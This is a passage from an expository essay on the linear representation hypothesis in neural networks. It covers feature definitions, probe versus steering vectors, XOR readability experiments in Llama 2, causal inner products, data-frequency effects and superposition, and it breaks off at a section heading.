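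Each feature thus has one vector for writing and another for reading. If we try to make the activation more cat-like by adding b_cat instead of f_cat, the "cat" coefficient rises by about 1.56, but the "happy" coefficient also falls by about 0.94. Wattenberg and Viégas mention several reports in which the best vector for predicting a model's behavior differed from the best one for steering it. They suggest other causes, including probes that pick up irrelevant correlations, but even a perfect probe can differ from the best steering vector because reading and writing use different vectors.

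The two vectors can differ much more than this. The dot product of b_i with the activation is the sum of c_j (b_i · f_j) over all features j. For an accurate reading, b_i · f_i must be close to 1 and b_i · f_j close to 0 for every other feature j. The formula doesn't include the dot products between representation vectors, so those vectors may point in almost the same direction.

Garg and colleagues prove this with a construction. They take a set of nearly orthogonal unit vectors, one for each feature, and two more vectors, p and q, that are nearly orthogonal to the set and to each other. Each feature's representation vector is its own unit vector plus a multiple of p, and its probe vector is the same unit vector plus the same multiple of q. If the multiple is 3, any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while a feature's representation and probe vectors have a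 cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The readings remain accurate because p and q are nearly orthogonal, so they add almost nothing to the dot product of a probe vector and a representation vector.

The construction depends on long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all representation and probe vectors have length at most 1 and the errors are close to zero, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly orthogonal. Giving only the representation vectors length 1, as Hänni and colleagues do, isn't enough to force this. The construction's probe vectors would then have length about 10, and a reading could multiply any noise in the activation by as much as 10. Arrangements of nearly parallel features therefore seem unlikely in a real network, although the proof doesn't rule them out.

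The distinction also clears up a confusion about sparse autoencoders. Their encoder weights compute the coefficients and their decoder weights supply the directions in the sum, and researchers have disagreed about which are the true feature vectors. On Garg and colleagues' account, each feature has both an encoder vector and a decoder vector.

### When reading fails

A layer can represent features linearly without making them linearly accessible, as in the example of the three directions in the plane. A perfect probe vector for f_3 would have to be orthogonal to both f_1 and f_2, but the only such vector in two dimensions is the zero vector. If we allow errors, any choice of probe vectors will still sometimes be wrong by more than 0.4, even when only one feature is active, with a coefficient of 1.

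The activation may still contain the information. If only one feature can be active at a time, we can identify it by comparing the activation's direction with the three candidates, but this requires more than a dot product. Prieto and colleagues similarly distinguish features that a linear decoder can recover from those that require a nonlinear one. Garg and colleagues prove that a layer needs more dimensions if its features must be linearly readable.

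A probe can also detect something that isn't one of the network's features. Olah gave an example in a 2023 essay on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Suppose a layer has features for combinations of color and shape, such as "red circle" and "red square", but none for colors alone. A linear probe can still predict "red" by adding up the features for all the red combinations, but Olah doesn't think we should say the layer has a "red" feature.

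Definitions also differ in how accurate a reading must be. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) say the standard definition is linear separability, which means that some vector has a larger dot product with every activation where the feature is present than with any where it is absent. A feature passes this test even if the readings are 0.501 when it is present and 0.499 when it is absent. They prefer to require every reading to be within a small error of 1 when the feature is present and of 0 when it is absent.

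Under the stricter definition, two neurons are enough to read two features, and the next layer can then determine whether both are present or whether at least one is. For some features that are only linearly separable, no MLP can make the answers to these questions linearly separable. A feature may therefore still be hard for the network to use even if a probe classifies every example correctly.

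### From decomposable to basis-aligned

Elhage and colleagues place linearity second in a list of four properties, each stricter than the one before:

| Property | What it requires | Example in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable | The activation divides into features whose meanings don't depend on one another's values | French and questions, stored in any recoverable way |
| Linear | Each feature has a direction, and the activation is their weighted sum | (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) |
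| Without superposition | No direction is a weighted sum of the others | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) |
| Basis-aligned | Every direction is a coordinate axis | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

They expect the first two properties to be widespread and the other two to hold only sometimes. Decomposability matters most to them.

The third property is weaker than orthogonality. The directions for "cat" and "happy" are not orthogonal, but neither is a multiple of the other, so probe vectors can separate the two features perfectly. If a layer has more features than dimensions, at least one direction must be a weighted sum of others, so linear probes cannot read every feature perfectly.

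The last property would make individual neurons the variables, and it requires a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues also allow for partial alignment, in which each feature direction involves only a few neurons.

### All features or some

The claim that "networks represent features as directions" could be about all features or only some. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind when he wrote his essay, distinguishes a weak version, in which some or many of the features a network uses have directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority do.

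Smith thinks that considerable evidence supports the weak version and that the strong version is much more speculative. Finding many features with directions doesn't show that the rest have them, especially if researchers search with methods that can find only directions. Hänni and colleagues' assumption is strong because it allows nothing in the activation besides the listed features. To express the weak version, we would have to add a remainder to the sum. This remainder might contain noise or variables that the network stores in some other way.

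Smith calls directions "atoms" and keeps "feature" for what they represent. This lets him treat interpretability as a separate assumption. A network could store every variable as a direction even if people couldn't understand many of those variables.

The weak version is less likely to be false, but it is hard to test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that defenders of the weak version can dismiss any counterexample by replying that it wasn't one of the "some" features. The strong version, as they state it, covers "all" features, so a single counterexample refutes it. Smith's own wording of the strong version allows for a few exceptions, so refuting it would take more than one.

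The survey found 447 new papers in 2025 that used the term "linear representation hypothesis", compared with 2 in 2022, and many of them assume it to justify a method. Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with many specific ones, each specifying a model, a layer, a feature, a set of inputs and an acceptable amount of error. They also ask researchers to say whether they are claiming that a linear function can recover the feature or that the model uses it.

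These smaller claims are much easier to refute, but together they no longer imply the original equation. The first kind concerns linear accessibility, measured by average error instead of maximum error. A layer could pass that test for every feature tried, including "red", even if its activations were not a weighted sum of those features' directions.

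## What counts as a feature

Whether an activation is a sum of feature directions depends on what counts as a feature, and researchers disagree about that. Elhage and colleagues want the word to cover a wide range of things they have observed. In vision models, these include detectors for curves and dog heads, and neurons that respond to famous people, emotions or regions of the world. In language models, they include directions for singular and plural words, and "action" neurons that help produce particular words. Elhage and colleagues couldn't find one satisfactory definition for all of these, so they offered three working definitions and warned against settling on one too early. Olah also says features are surprisingly hard to define, and adds another definition.

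### Four working definitions

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. "Contains a car" would be a feature of a photograph, and so would "contains a car or a cat" and the brightness of the 40th pixel. This definition requires no judgment about what is meaningful, but it excludes almost nothing. Just five yes-or-no properties can be combined into about 4.3 billion yes-or-no functions. The distinction between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons would also disappear. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs would respond to a single feature, "cat face, car front or cat leg".

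Another definition counts only properties that people can recognize. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used it in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to search seven language models for over 100 features, with probes limited to a few neurons each. This definition suits experiments because someone has to label the examples, but it excludes anything people don't understand. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. If AlphaFold discovered an important chemical structure that people didn't recognize at first, it would be odd to say the structure wasn't a feature.

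A name doesn't identify a property exactly. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if a probe for politicians is trained only on people's names, it can't distinguish "politician" from "political", which would also apply to "The Democratic Party". If the examples that aren't politicians are random words, it can't distinguish "politician" from "person". Lee and colleagues note that two well-known papers studied "gender", but one looked at changing "king" to "queen" and the other at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Researchers can also miss a feature by testing for the wrong property. Probes read the board in an Othello-playing model much better when researchers trained them to label pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

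Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, even if nobody can name them. But "independent" is hard to define. Statistical independence would be too strict, because cars and roads often appear together in photographs and we would still want to count them as two features. If "independent" instead means that people can understand each unit separately, the definition again depends on people. Olah admits that the definition is fuzzy but suspects it is getting at something more fundamental.

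Even the person who builds a dataset can misidentify its features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used artificial data inspired by pairs of colors and shapes, such as a red triangle, and reported that sparse autoencoders learned combinations instead of the true features. After a commenter worked through the mathematics, the author agreed that the first dataset's true features weren't the intended ones. The statistics of the data determined the true features.

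*Toy Models of Superposition* treats a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curves qualify because many vision models above a certain size have neurons that detect them. Properties without names can also qualify. Arbitrary mixtures of features probably don't, because features are less likely to share a neuron when the network has plenty of neurons.

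Elhage and colleagues call this definition slightly circular. They also concede that it is unhelpful for features that researchers have only seen in superposition, which are much more common. There may also be no model size at which the list of features stops changing. Gurnee and colleagues compared models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that some features gained their own neurons in larger models, others split into finer features, and many stayed the same or appeared somewhat randomly. If "French" splits into "French noun" and "French verb" in a larger model, it isn't clear which model's features the definition should count.

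### Cars, cats and red triangles

| Definition | A "car and cat" detector | "Red triangle", stored only as "red" plus "triangle" | A property nobody can name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | Feature | Feature | Feature |
| A property people can recognize | Feature, strictly speaking | Feature | Not a feature |
| An independent unit | Not a feature | Not a feature | Feature |
| Its own neuron in a large enough network | Probably not | Depends on the training data | Feature |

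Olah's "car and cat detector" responds to both cars and cats. He thinks a car detector corresponds to something important in the world, while the combined detector is an arbitrary mixture, and he wants a definition of "feature" that separates the two. Requiring a feature to be a property people can recognize isn't enough, because people can easily describe the mixture too.

Sparsity gives a reason to prefer separate features for cars and cats over mixtures of the two. Suppose f_car and f_cat are orthogonal unit vectors. Then f_+ = (f_car + f_cat)/√2 and f_− = (f_car − f_cat)/√2 are also orthogonal unit vectors, and they can describe the same activations. But if a photograph of a car has activation 2 f_car, rewriting it with the mixtures gives √2 f_+ + √2 f_−, which has two terms instead of one. Most photographs with a car or a cat contain only one of them, so the separate features usually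 give the shorter description. If cars and cats always appeared together, f_+ alone would be enough, and separating them would not help a network trained on those photographs.

"Red triangle" is a harder case because the combination is useful and has an obvious name. Suppose a layer has orthogonal unit directions f_red and f_triangle, each with a coefficient of 0 or 1. The dot product of the activation with f_red + f_triangle is 2 for a red triangle, 1 for a red square or a blue triangle, and 0 for a blue square. A probe with a threshold of 1.5 would identify red triangles perfectly, although the layer stores only that they are red and that they are triangles.

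The layer would have a separate "red triangle" feature if it added another vector whenever both properties were present. Sanderson's hypothetical network does this when it adds a "basketball" direction for Michael Jordan. A network trained on photographs of European roads might do it for red triangles because they are warning signs there.

Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023) describes a layer that has a feature for each pair of color and shape, such as "red circle", and none for colors or shapes alone. A neuron in the next layer can then respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. No single neuron could do this if the layer had only separate color and shape features.

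### The exclusive-or

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two properties is true when exactly one of them is true. Olah's selection is the XOR of "black" and "triangle". It includes black circles and white triangles, which each have one of the properties, and excludes black triangles, which have both, and white circles, which have neither.

A linear probe can't read the XOR of A and B from an activation that is just the sum of their vectors. The probe's output changes by one fixed amount when A becomes true and by another when B does. The average output for "neither" and "both" is therefore the same as the average for "only A" and "only B", so no threshold can separate the first two cases from the last two. A probe can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by detecting "A or B", which gives 75 percent accuracy if the cases are equally common.

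Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested in an online discussion that language models often make XORs of features readable even when the XORs have no obvious use. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to disprove it. He describes them in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) and concludes that Shah was right.

Marks used Llama 2 13B and 3,000 statements about cities, half of them negated, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." He put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the others. For each statement, he recorded the layer 14 residual stream at the final period, which is a vector of 5,120 numbers. He trained linear probes on 80 percent of these vectors and tested them on the rest. One probe was trained to detect the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word 'not'". A model has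 no obvious need for this XOR, but the probe's accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect. The same was true of every other XOR that Marks tried, including one for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

He also repeated the test after shuffling the model's weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe's accuracy didn't exceed 75 percent. The model must therefore have learned something that makes the XOR readable.

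Replies to the post report weaker results, so XORs evidently aren't equally readable in every model. One commenter tested a different model on 100,000 Amazon reviews, using the XOR of the speaker's name and the review's sentiment. Probes for each property were more than 90 percent accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most 75 percent, although the commenter had low confidence in this result. Another commenter reported that XOR probes on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, exceeded 75 percent accuracy only in the last layer and at one point in training.

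One commenter suggested that a model may compute A slightly differently when B is also present. For example, suppose the activation is A f_A + B f_B + AB e, where A and B are 0 or 1, and e is a vector of length 0.1 that is orthogonal to f_A and f_B. The XOR equals A + B − 2AB, so a probe can compute it by adding the readings along f_A and f_B and subtracting 20 times the reading along the direction of e. A small, consistent side effect of computing A and B is therefore enough for a probe to recover their XOR, even if the model has no use for it.

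This would explain why XORs can be readable but not prominent. In Marks's data, "Alice" and "not" were visible among the three directions along which the activations varied most, but their XOR was visible only from about the sixth direction onward. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network that computes whether pairs of its inputs are both active. Reading an XOR from it required weights of up to about 13, compared with at most 4 for a single input. Researchers usually penalize large weights when they train probes, which favors single properties over XORs.

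Shah offered another explanation, that some XORs are useful. The word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, so a model might well combine it with many other properties. A model seems less likely to combine "true" with "banana".

### Why readable properties may not be variables

If the XOR of any two readable properties is also readable, we can't identify a network's variables by listing everything that a probe can find. Twenty yes-or-no properties form 190 pairs, and over a million combinations if we include larger groups. Marks's results don't show that XORs of large groups are readable, so a million is the worst case, but even the pairs would greatly outnumber the original properties.

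We also can't solve the problem by excluding every XOR. "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" is true because it names the wrong country and contains "not". For statements like this, truth is the XOR of "names the right country" and "contains 'not'", and truth is probably more important to the model than either of them. Each of the three is also the XOR of the other two, so we can't tell from logic alone which one is the combination.

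The problem also affects what probes learn. If B is false in all the training examples, A and "A XOR B" have identical values in those examples but opposite values whenever B is true. Marks argues that if the two were equally prominent, a probe for A trained on those examples would rely on both and be right only half the time once B became true. In practice, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but a probe trained on ordinary statements did much worse on negated ones. The greater prominence of some properties seems to partly protect probes. Prominence may therefore be evidence that a property is one of the network's variables, but it is weak, since a model could use a small signal and ignore a large one.

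### Inputs and effects

We can describe a feature by its effect on the model's output as well as by the inputs that activate it. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, one learned feature is active on the word "the" in texts about materials science. This is a strange category of input, but the feature's effect is easier to understand because it makes words like "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering" more likely to come next.

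The two approaches can also count features differently. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that rotates information about the previous word, to keep it distinct, and adds it to the vector for the current word. The vector could then contain two directions for "toxic", one for each word. A person who labels passages as toxic might regard these as one feature, and a probe might use either direction. But toxicity in the current word could affect the model's next word much more than toxicity in the previous word, in which case a person who studied effects would find two features.

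Philosophers have long debated whether a representation gets its meaning from its causes or its effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) asks what would make a direction represent cats instead of dogs or cat-shaped things. Suppose a direction is active for both cats and a cat-shaped cushion, and the model writes "cat" in both cases. If the inputs alone determine the meaning, the direction represents cat-shaped things, and its activation for the cushion is not an error. If the effect matters, we can say that the direction represents cats and that its activation for the cushion is an error. Researchers who want to find a model's errors need some account of meaning that includes effects.

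Defining features by their effects is also a problem, because combinations of features have effects too. Adding f_car + f_cat to an activation could change the output just as adding f_car could. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* therefore sets three conditions: features should have a reasonably clear meaning, play a causal role in the model and be "in their most atomic form". The last condition excludes arbitrary combinations even if they meet the other two. This is the answer Olah wants, but it doesn't provide a way to recognize an atomic direction.

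Showing that a direction predicts a concept takes different evidence from showing that it affects the output. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, we know only that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations makes the model refuse, we know that the change has this effect under the conditions tested, but it might not be how the model usually refuses. Marks says he would normally require a model to use a property before saying that it represents the property linearly. His experiments deliberately tested only whether properties could be read from the activations, so they don't show whether Llama uses the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

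### One word for several objects

Papers that agree about all of this may still use "feature" to mean different things. Joshi and colleagues list four uses in mechanistic interpretability: neurons, directions, the units of a sparse autoencoder, and the components of a circuit (a part of a network that carries out a particular task). They contrast these with causal representation learning, which tries to recover the factors that produced the data. In their main text, they call any subspace of a layer's representation a feature, even if the subspace has more than one dimension or means nothing to a person.

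Recent papers still define "feature" differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit in a sparse autoencoder and treats that unit's relation to human concepts as an open question.

| What "feature" refers to | Where the use appears | What determines how many there are |
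|---|---|---|
| A property of the input | Gurnee and colleagues | Which properties people distinguish |
| A neuron | Early interpretability work | The network's architecture |
| A direction with an interpretable meaning | *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* | What the network learned and what people can interpret |
| A unit in a sparse autoencoder | *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* | The size that researchers choose for the autoencoder |
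| A factor that produced the data | Causal representation learning | The process that produced the data |

The number in a claim such as "this layer has 16,000 features" could be something researchers discovered about the network or a setting they chose before training an autoencoder. Williams and colleagues recommend using philosophy's distinction between a representation's content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and its vehicle, the neuron or direction that carries the content. Researchers can then ask separately what a model represents and how it does so.

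The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. If researchers define a feature as a direction, the claim can't be false, because a variable stored in any other way wouldn't count as a feature. To test the claim, they have to specify a feature by its meaning or effect and then check whether the network represents it as a direction.

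## Why a network might store variables as directions

Even before testing any particular feature, we have reasons to expect a network to store variables as directions. Some come from what a layer can easily compute, and others from how a language model turns its last activation vector into a prediction.

### Three benefits of linear codes

Linear maps do the vast majority of the arithmetic in a neural network. Elhage and colleagues argue that this makes directions the natural way for a network to store variables, and they name three benefits.

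A network might store variables as directions because simple algorithms produce linear codes anyway. A neuron that detects curves activates more strongly when its input better matches its weights, and an MLP's output is a sum of the fixed columns of its output weight matrix, weighted by such activations. But this sum has one term per neuron, and many neurons are polysemantic, so a term may not correspond to a single variable. A layer with random weights also produces such a sum, so the form of the sum is not evidence that its terms mean anything.

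The next layer can also read a linearly accessible feature in a single step. Suppose instead that a layer stores a quantity x between 0 and 10 and a quantity y between 0 and 1 as one number, by rounding x down to a whole number and adding y, so that 7.2 and 0.4 become 7.4. This saves a dimension and loses only the fractional part of x, but multiplying 7.4 by a weight can't separate the two quantities. One layer would have to compute the whole-number part, using several ReLUs to build a staircase function, before the layer after it could use y. The code is also fragile. If the stored number drifts from 7.01 to 6.99, the value of y jumps from 0.01 to 0.99.

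Elhage and colleagues concede that networks can build nonlinear codes and read them over several layers, and they describe the claim that such codes are generally inefficient as an intuition. A network as deep as GPT-3 might be able to use an extra step to read a nonlinear code, especially if dimensions are scarce. Lee and colleagues cite work in which GRUs, an older kind of recurrent network, represent a token's position by concentric layers instead of a direction. The argument from reading also supports only the claim that variables are linearly accessible, not the claim that the full activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors.

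The last benefit is generalization. The invented layer has directions for French and for questions. Suppose the next layer has learned from French statements to respond to f_1, the French direction. It will respond equally strongly to a French question, even if it has never processed one, because f_1 has the same coefficient in both. If French questions had an unrelated vector, the network would have to learn about them separately. Elhage and colleagues say only that directions "may" help with generalization. Sharing what is learned can also cause errors, as with the attention head that made "keep … in bay" more likely.

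These benefits explain why linear codes would be useful, but not why training would produce them. For language models, a more specific argument starts from the formula for the output.

### Predictions from dot products

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, begin with the last step of a language model. Let a be the last layer's activation vector for a text x, and let u_y be a vector that the model stores for each token y. The probability that y comes next is

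P(y | x) = exp(a · u_y) / Σ_v exp(a · u_v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This function, the softmax, turns a list of dot products into probabilities. The denominator is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = a · (u_queen − u_king)

If the right-hand side is 2, "queen" is about 7.4 times as likely as "king". The vector u_queen − u_king is therefore a perfect linear probe for the model's preference between these two words. This is true of any model with a softmax output, even an untrained one.

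If gender is a direction, the same vector has to work for the pair "man" and "woman" and for the French pair "roi" and "reine". Park and colleagues define a concept by such pairs, whose words differ only in the concept's value. They prove that if the difference between the two token vectors in every pair is a positive multiple of one vector b_gender, then b_gender measures the model's log-odds between the two words in each pair, up to a scale that depends on the pair.

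They also define a writing vector f_gender. Adding it to a makes feminine words more likely than their masculine counterparts without changing the odds of, say, French over English. For this to work, f_gender · b_gender must be positive and f_gender · b_French must be zero. As in Garg and colleagues' account, reading and writing use different vectors.

These theorems assume that the differences are parallel.

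### How training lines up the differences

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why the differences might become parallel. The paper uses a simplified language with a set of yes-or-no concepts, in which each combination of values has its own token. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is about royalty, but it could still be "king" or "queen".

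One reason concerns texts that leave a concept open. Suppose the odds of female over male are the same in all of them. A model that has learned these odds must satisfy

a · (u_queen − u_king) = a · (u_woman − u_man)

for the activation vector a of every such text. The two differences can then disagree only in directions that are orthogonal to all these activation vectors. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but real texts about nurses and soldiers don't give the same odds. Jiang and colleagues themselves call it stringent.

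The other reason is how training works on texts that settle the concept. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. After "She is the", the correct probability of "king" in the simplified language is zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the loss can always fall further if a · (u_queen − u_king) increases. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, therefore keeps adding to u_queen − u_king. It adds to u_woman − u_man in nearly the same direction, because the same texts cause both changes.

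Suppose the two differences start as (0, 1) and (0, −1). If training adds (10, 0) to each, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity, which is their dot product after scaling both to length 1, rises from −1 to 0.98.

Jiang and colleagues prove that this similarity approaches 1 in a reduced version of the training problem, with a simplified loss and fixed activation vectors for the texts. If the texts' vectors are also trained, and all vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length, the reading and writing vectors end up pointing the same way too.

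In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average similarity was at least 0.97, even though the concepts depended on one another in random ways. The models were trained on the ordinary loss, which makes the simplifications in the proof less worrying. They had as many dimensions as there were concepts, but Jiang and colleagues report that representations were still reasonably linear with fewer dimensions.

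They also compared French and Spanish passages in LLaMA-2, a real language model. The average difference between the passages' vectors aligned more closely with the differences between French and Spanish words than with the differences for unrelated concepts. The match was weaker than in the simulations, as one would expect if real language only partly resembles the simplified one.

### Choosing an inner product

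Researchers often use the angle between two concept vectors to measure how related the concepts are. Park and colleagues point out that training doesn't determine these angles. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every token vector and halve the first coordinate of every activation vector. The dot product of any token vector with any activation vector stays the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the orthogonal differences between token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not orthogonal.

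Reading vectors and writing vectors are both lists of d numbers, but they change differently when the coordinates change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no rule can consistently convert one kind into the other without an inner product, a generalization of the dot product that determines lengths and angles.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes two concepts orthogonal if they can vary freely. Gender and the choice between English and French can, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They call this a causal inner product. To estimate it, they assume that if we draw a token at random from the vocabulary, its value for one such concept tells us nothing about its value for another. Several formulas satisfy this assumption, and they pick a simple one:

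⟨v, w⟩ = v · (C⁻¹ w)

Here C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The formula is equivalent to stretching the space until the token vectors vary equally in all directions (called whitening), then taking an ordinary dot product. In the stretched space, a concept's reading and writing vectors point the same way.

Park and colleagues tested this on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, gender and translation between languages. For each word pair, they checked whether the difference between its two word vectors lined up with the average difference for the concept's other pairs. For 26 concepts, these differences lined up much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, though those for related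 concepts, such as different verb forms, were less so.

The orthogonality result is much weaker evidence than it looks. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that whitening makes almost everything almost orthogonal. They reran the code from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that extends the approach to categories such as "animal" and "mammal". Joy and sadness came out nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories of random objects also came out nearly orthogonal, and the pattern persisted when Golechha and colleagues replaced the model's token vectors with untrained ones.

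High dimensionality accounts for much of this near-orthogonality. The cosine similarity of two random vectors in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is about 0.02 for the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions. Some of the non-orthogonal cases in LLaMA-2 are less informative than they might seem because they follow from arithmetic. The changes from "walk" to "walks" and from "walk" to "walking" both subtract the vector for "walk", so we should expect them to overlap.

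The criticism doesn't weaken the other evidence for 26 of the 27 concepts, because that test included random word pairs as a comparison. It also doesn't affect the theorems about the softmax.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, later tested the causal inner product by using it to carry concept vectors from one language to another in 17 models. It beat a simpler method 50.3 percent of the time. A version that applied the same amounts of stretching along random directions did so 51.0 percent of the time. The particular directions in Park and colleagues' formula therefore gave no measurable advantage on this task, though they could still matter for others.

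### The theory covers the wrong layer

The proofs apply only to the last layer, whose activation vector goes directly into the softmax, as Lee and colleagues stress in their survey. A vector from an earlier layer first passes through attention layers and MLPs, so the log odds of two words needn't be a linear function of it. Park and colleagues also say they don't address intermediate layers.

Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues cite probing and steering studies of sentiment and political perspective that got their best results in middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 for properties including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy. Reported nonlinear representations come most often from the last layer. If the softmax were the main reason for linear structure, we would expect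 the opposite pattern.

Part of the mismatch may come from studying different concepts. Park and colleagues' definition requires pairs of single tokens, and Golechha and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy this way. The last layer's activations are used directly to predict the next token, so properties of a whole passage may well be more prominent in earlier layers. This could explain why probes work better there, but not why the network stores these properties as directions.

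The three benefits apply to early layers as well as middle ones, so they don't predict a peak in the middle. Lee and colleagues treat the question as open.

### Facts that often appear together

None of these arguments explains why a single model represents some relations linearly and not others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the answer in the training data. They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as countries and their capitals, in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). The OLMo models come with their training data and copies saved during training, so the researchers could count what each of eight copies had been trained on.

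"Linear" means something slightly different in this study. For each relation, Merullo and colleagues used eight examples to estimate a matrix and an offset. Together, these map a middle-layer vector for the subject, such as Miles Davis, to the last-layer vector that produces the answer, "trumpet". They then used this map to edit the subject's vector, for example to make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. The score for a relation was the proportion of these edits that worked. A high score suggests that the subject's vector contains the answer in a form that a linear map can extract and change.

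The score was closely related to how often the subject and object appeared in the same stretch of training text, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Above a certain average number of joint appearances, the score was consistently over 0.9:

| Model | Approximate joint appearances needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 |
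| GPT-J | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 |

The stage of training made little difference. If a relation passed the threshold early in training, the model very probably already had a good linear map for it. The larger models needed fewer appearances, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The relationship was strong enough that the researchers could use scores like these, along with the model's own probabilities, to estimate how often an object occurred in the training data. Their estimates were within a factor of ten about 70 percent of the time.

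The study didn't change the training data, so frequency may not be the cause. Facts that appear often could also be simpler or more regular than rare ones. A controlled experiment would train otherwise identical models on datasets that differ only in the number of joint appearances.

Rare facts might also have linear representations that are too noisy to detect. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that different models represent common words more similarly than rare ones. Their results are consistent with noise that is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that appears 100 times as often would have a tenth of the noise.

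Noise alone doesn't seem to explain one of Merullo and colleagues' exceptions. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average, but given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84 percent of the time. Edits with the linear map worked only 44 percent of the time. Noise that hid the answer from the map should also have made the answer harder for the model to retrieve. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts, but it may use a nonlinear method or several linear maps that each work for some stars.

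## Few features or many

The arguments for linear codes explain why a network might store a variable as a direction, but not how many directions a layer has. Hänni and colleagues describe two possibilities. A layer may have few features, with m at most d, and then any number of them can be active together, so activations are dense combinations of a small dictionary. Or m may be larger than d, perhaps much larger, with only a small number k of features active on any one input, so activations are sparse combinations of a large dictionary.

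Neither option covers a layer with more than d features that are mostly active at once. An activation has only d numbers, which can't determine more than d coefficients that all vary freely.

### Composition and superposition

Hänni and colleagues say their question roughly matches a contrast that Olah drew in his 2023 note on distributed representations. His examples, from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, are codes for colored shapes in which each neuron is either on or off. With four colors and four shapes, a network could use 16 neurons, one for each colored shape. It could also use eight, one for each color and one for each shape, so that a green square turns on two neurons. Or it could number the 16 colored shapes and represent each number in binary, which takes four neurons.

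Olah calls the eight-neuron code composition. With this code, the next layer can respond to "green" for any shape, including shapes that were never green in training. He calls the four-neuron code maximal superposition. It uses the fewest neurons, but a linear function generally can't pick out "green", and the code can't represent two objects at once. Olah argues that two benefits often credited to distributed representations, good generalization and room for more features than neurons, come from different, competing strategies.

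Ten on-off neurons have 2^10 = 1,024 states. Ten features that combine freely use all of them, so there is no room for an eleventh. If only one item can be present at a time, the same neurons can represent 1,024 items. If up to two features can be active together, the neurons can represent at most 44 features, since 44 features have 991 such combinations and 45 have 1,036. When features rarely occur together, a network can therefore use the spare states to represent more features. These counts are only upper limits, because they don't account for whether the next layer could recover the features from the neurons' states.

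Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, show that in exchange, a network loses the ability to distinguish some combinations of features. They represent red, green and blue as three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Every mixture of at most two of these colors has its own vector. White contains all three at full strength, so the vectors cancel and white gets the same activation as black.

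### Three methods for finding a few features

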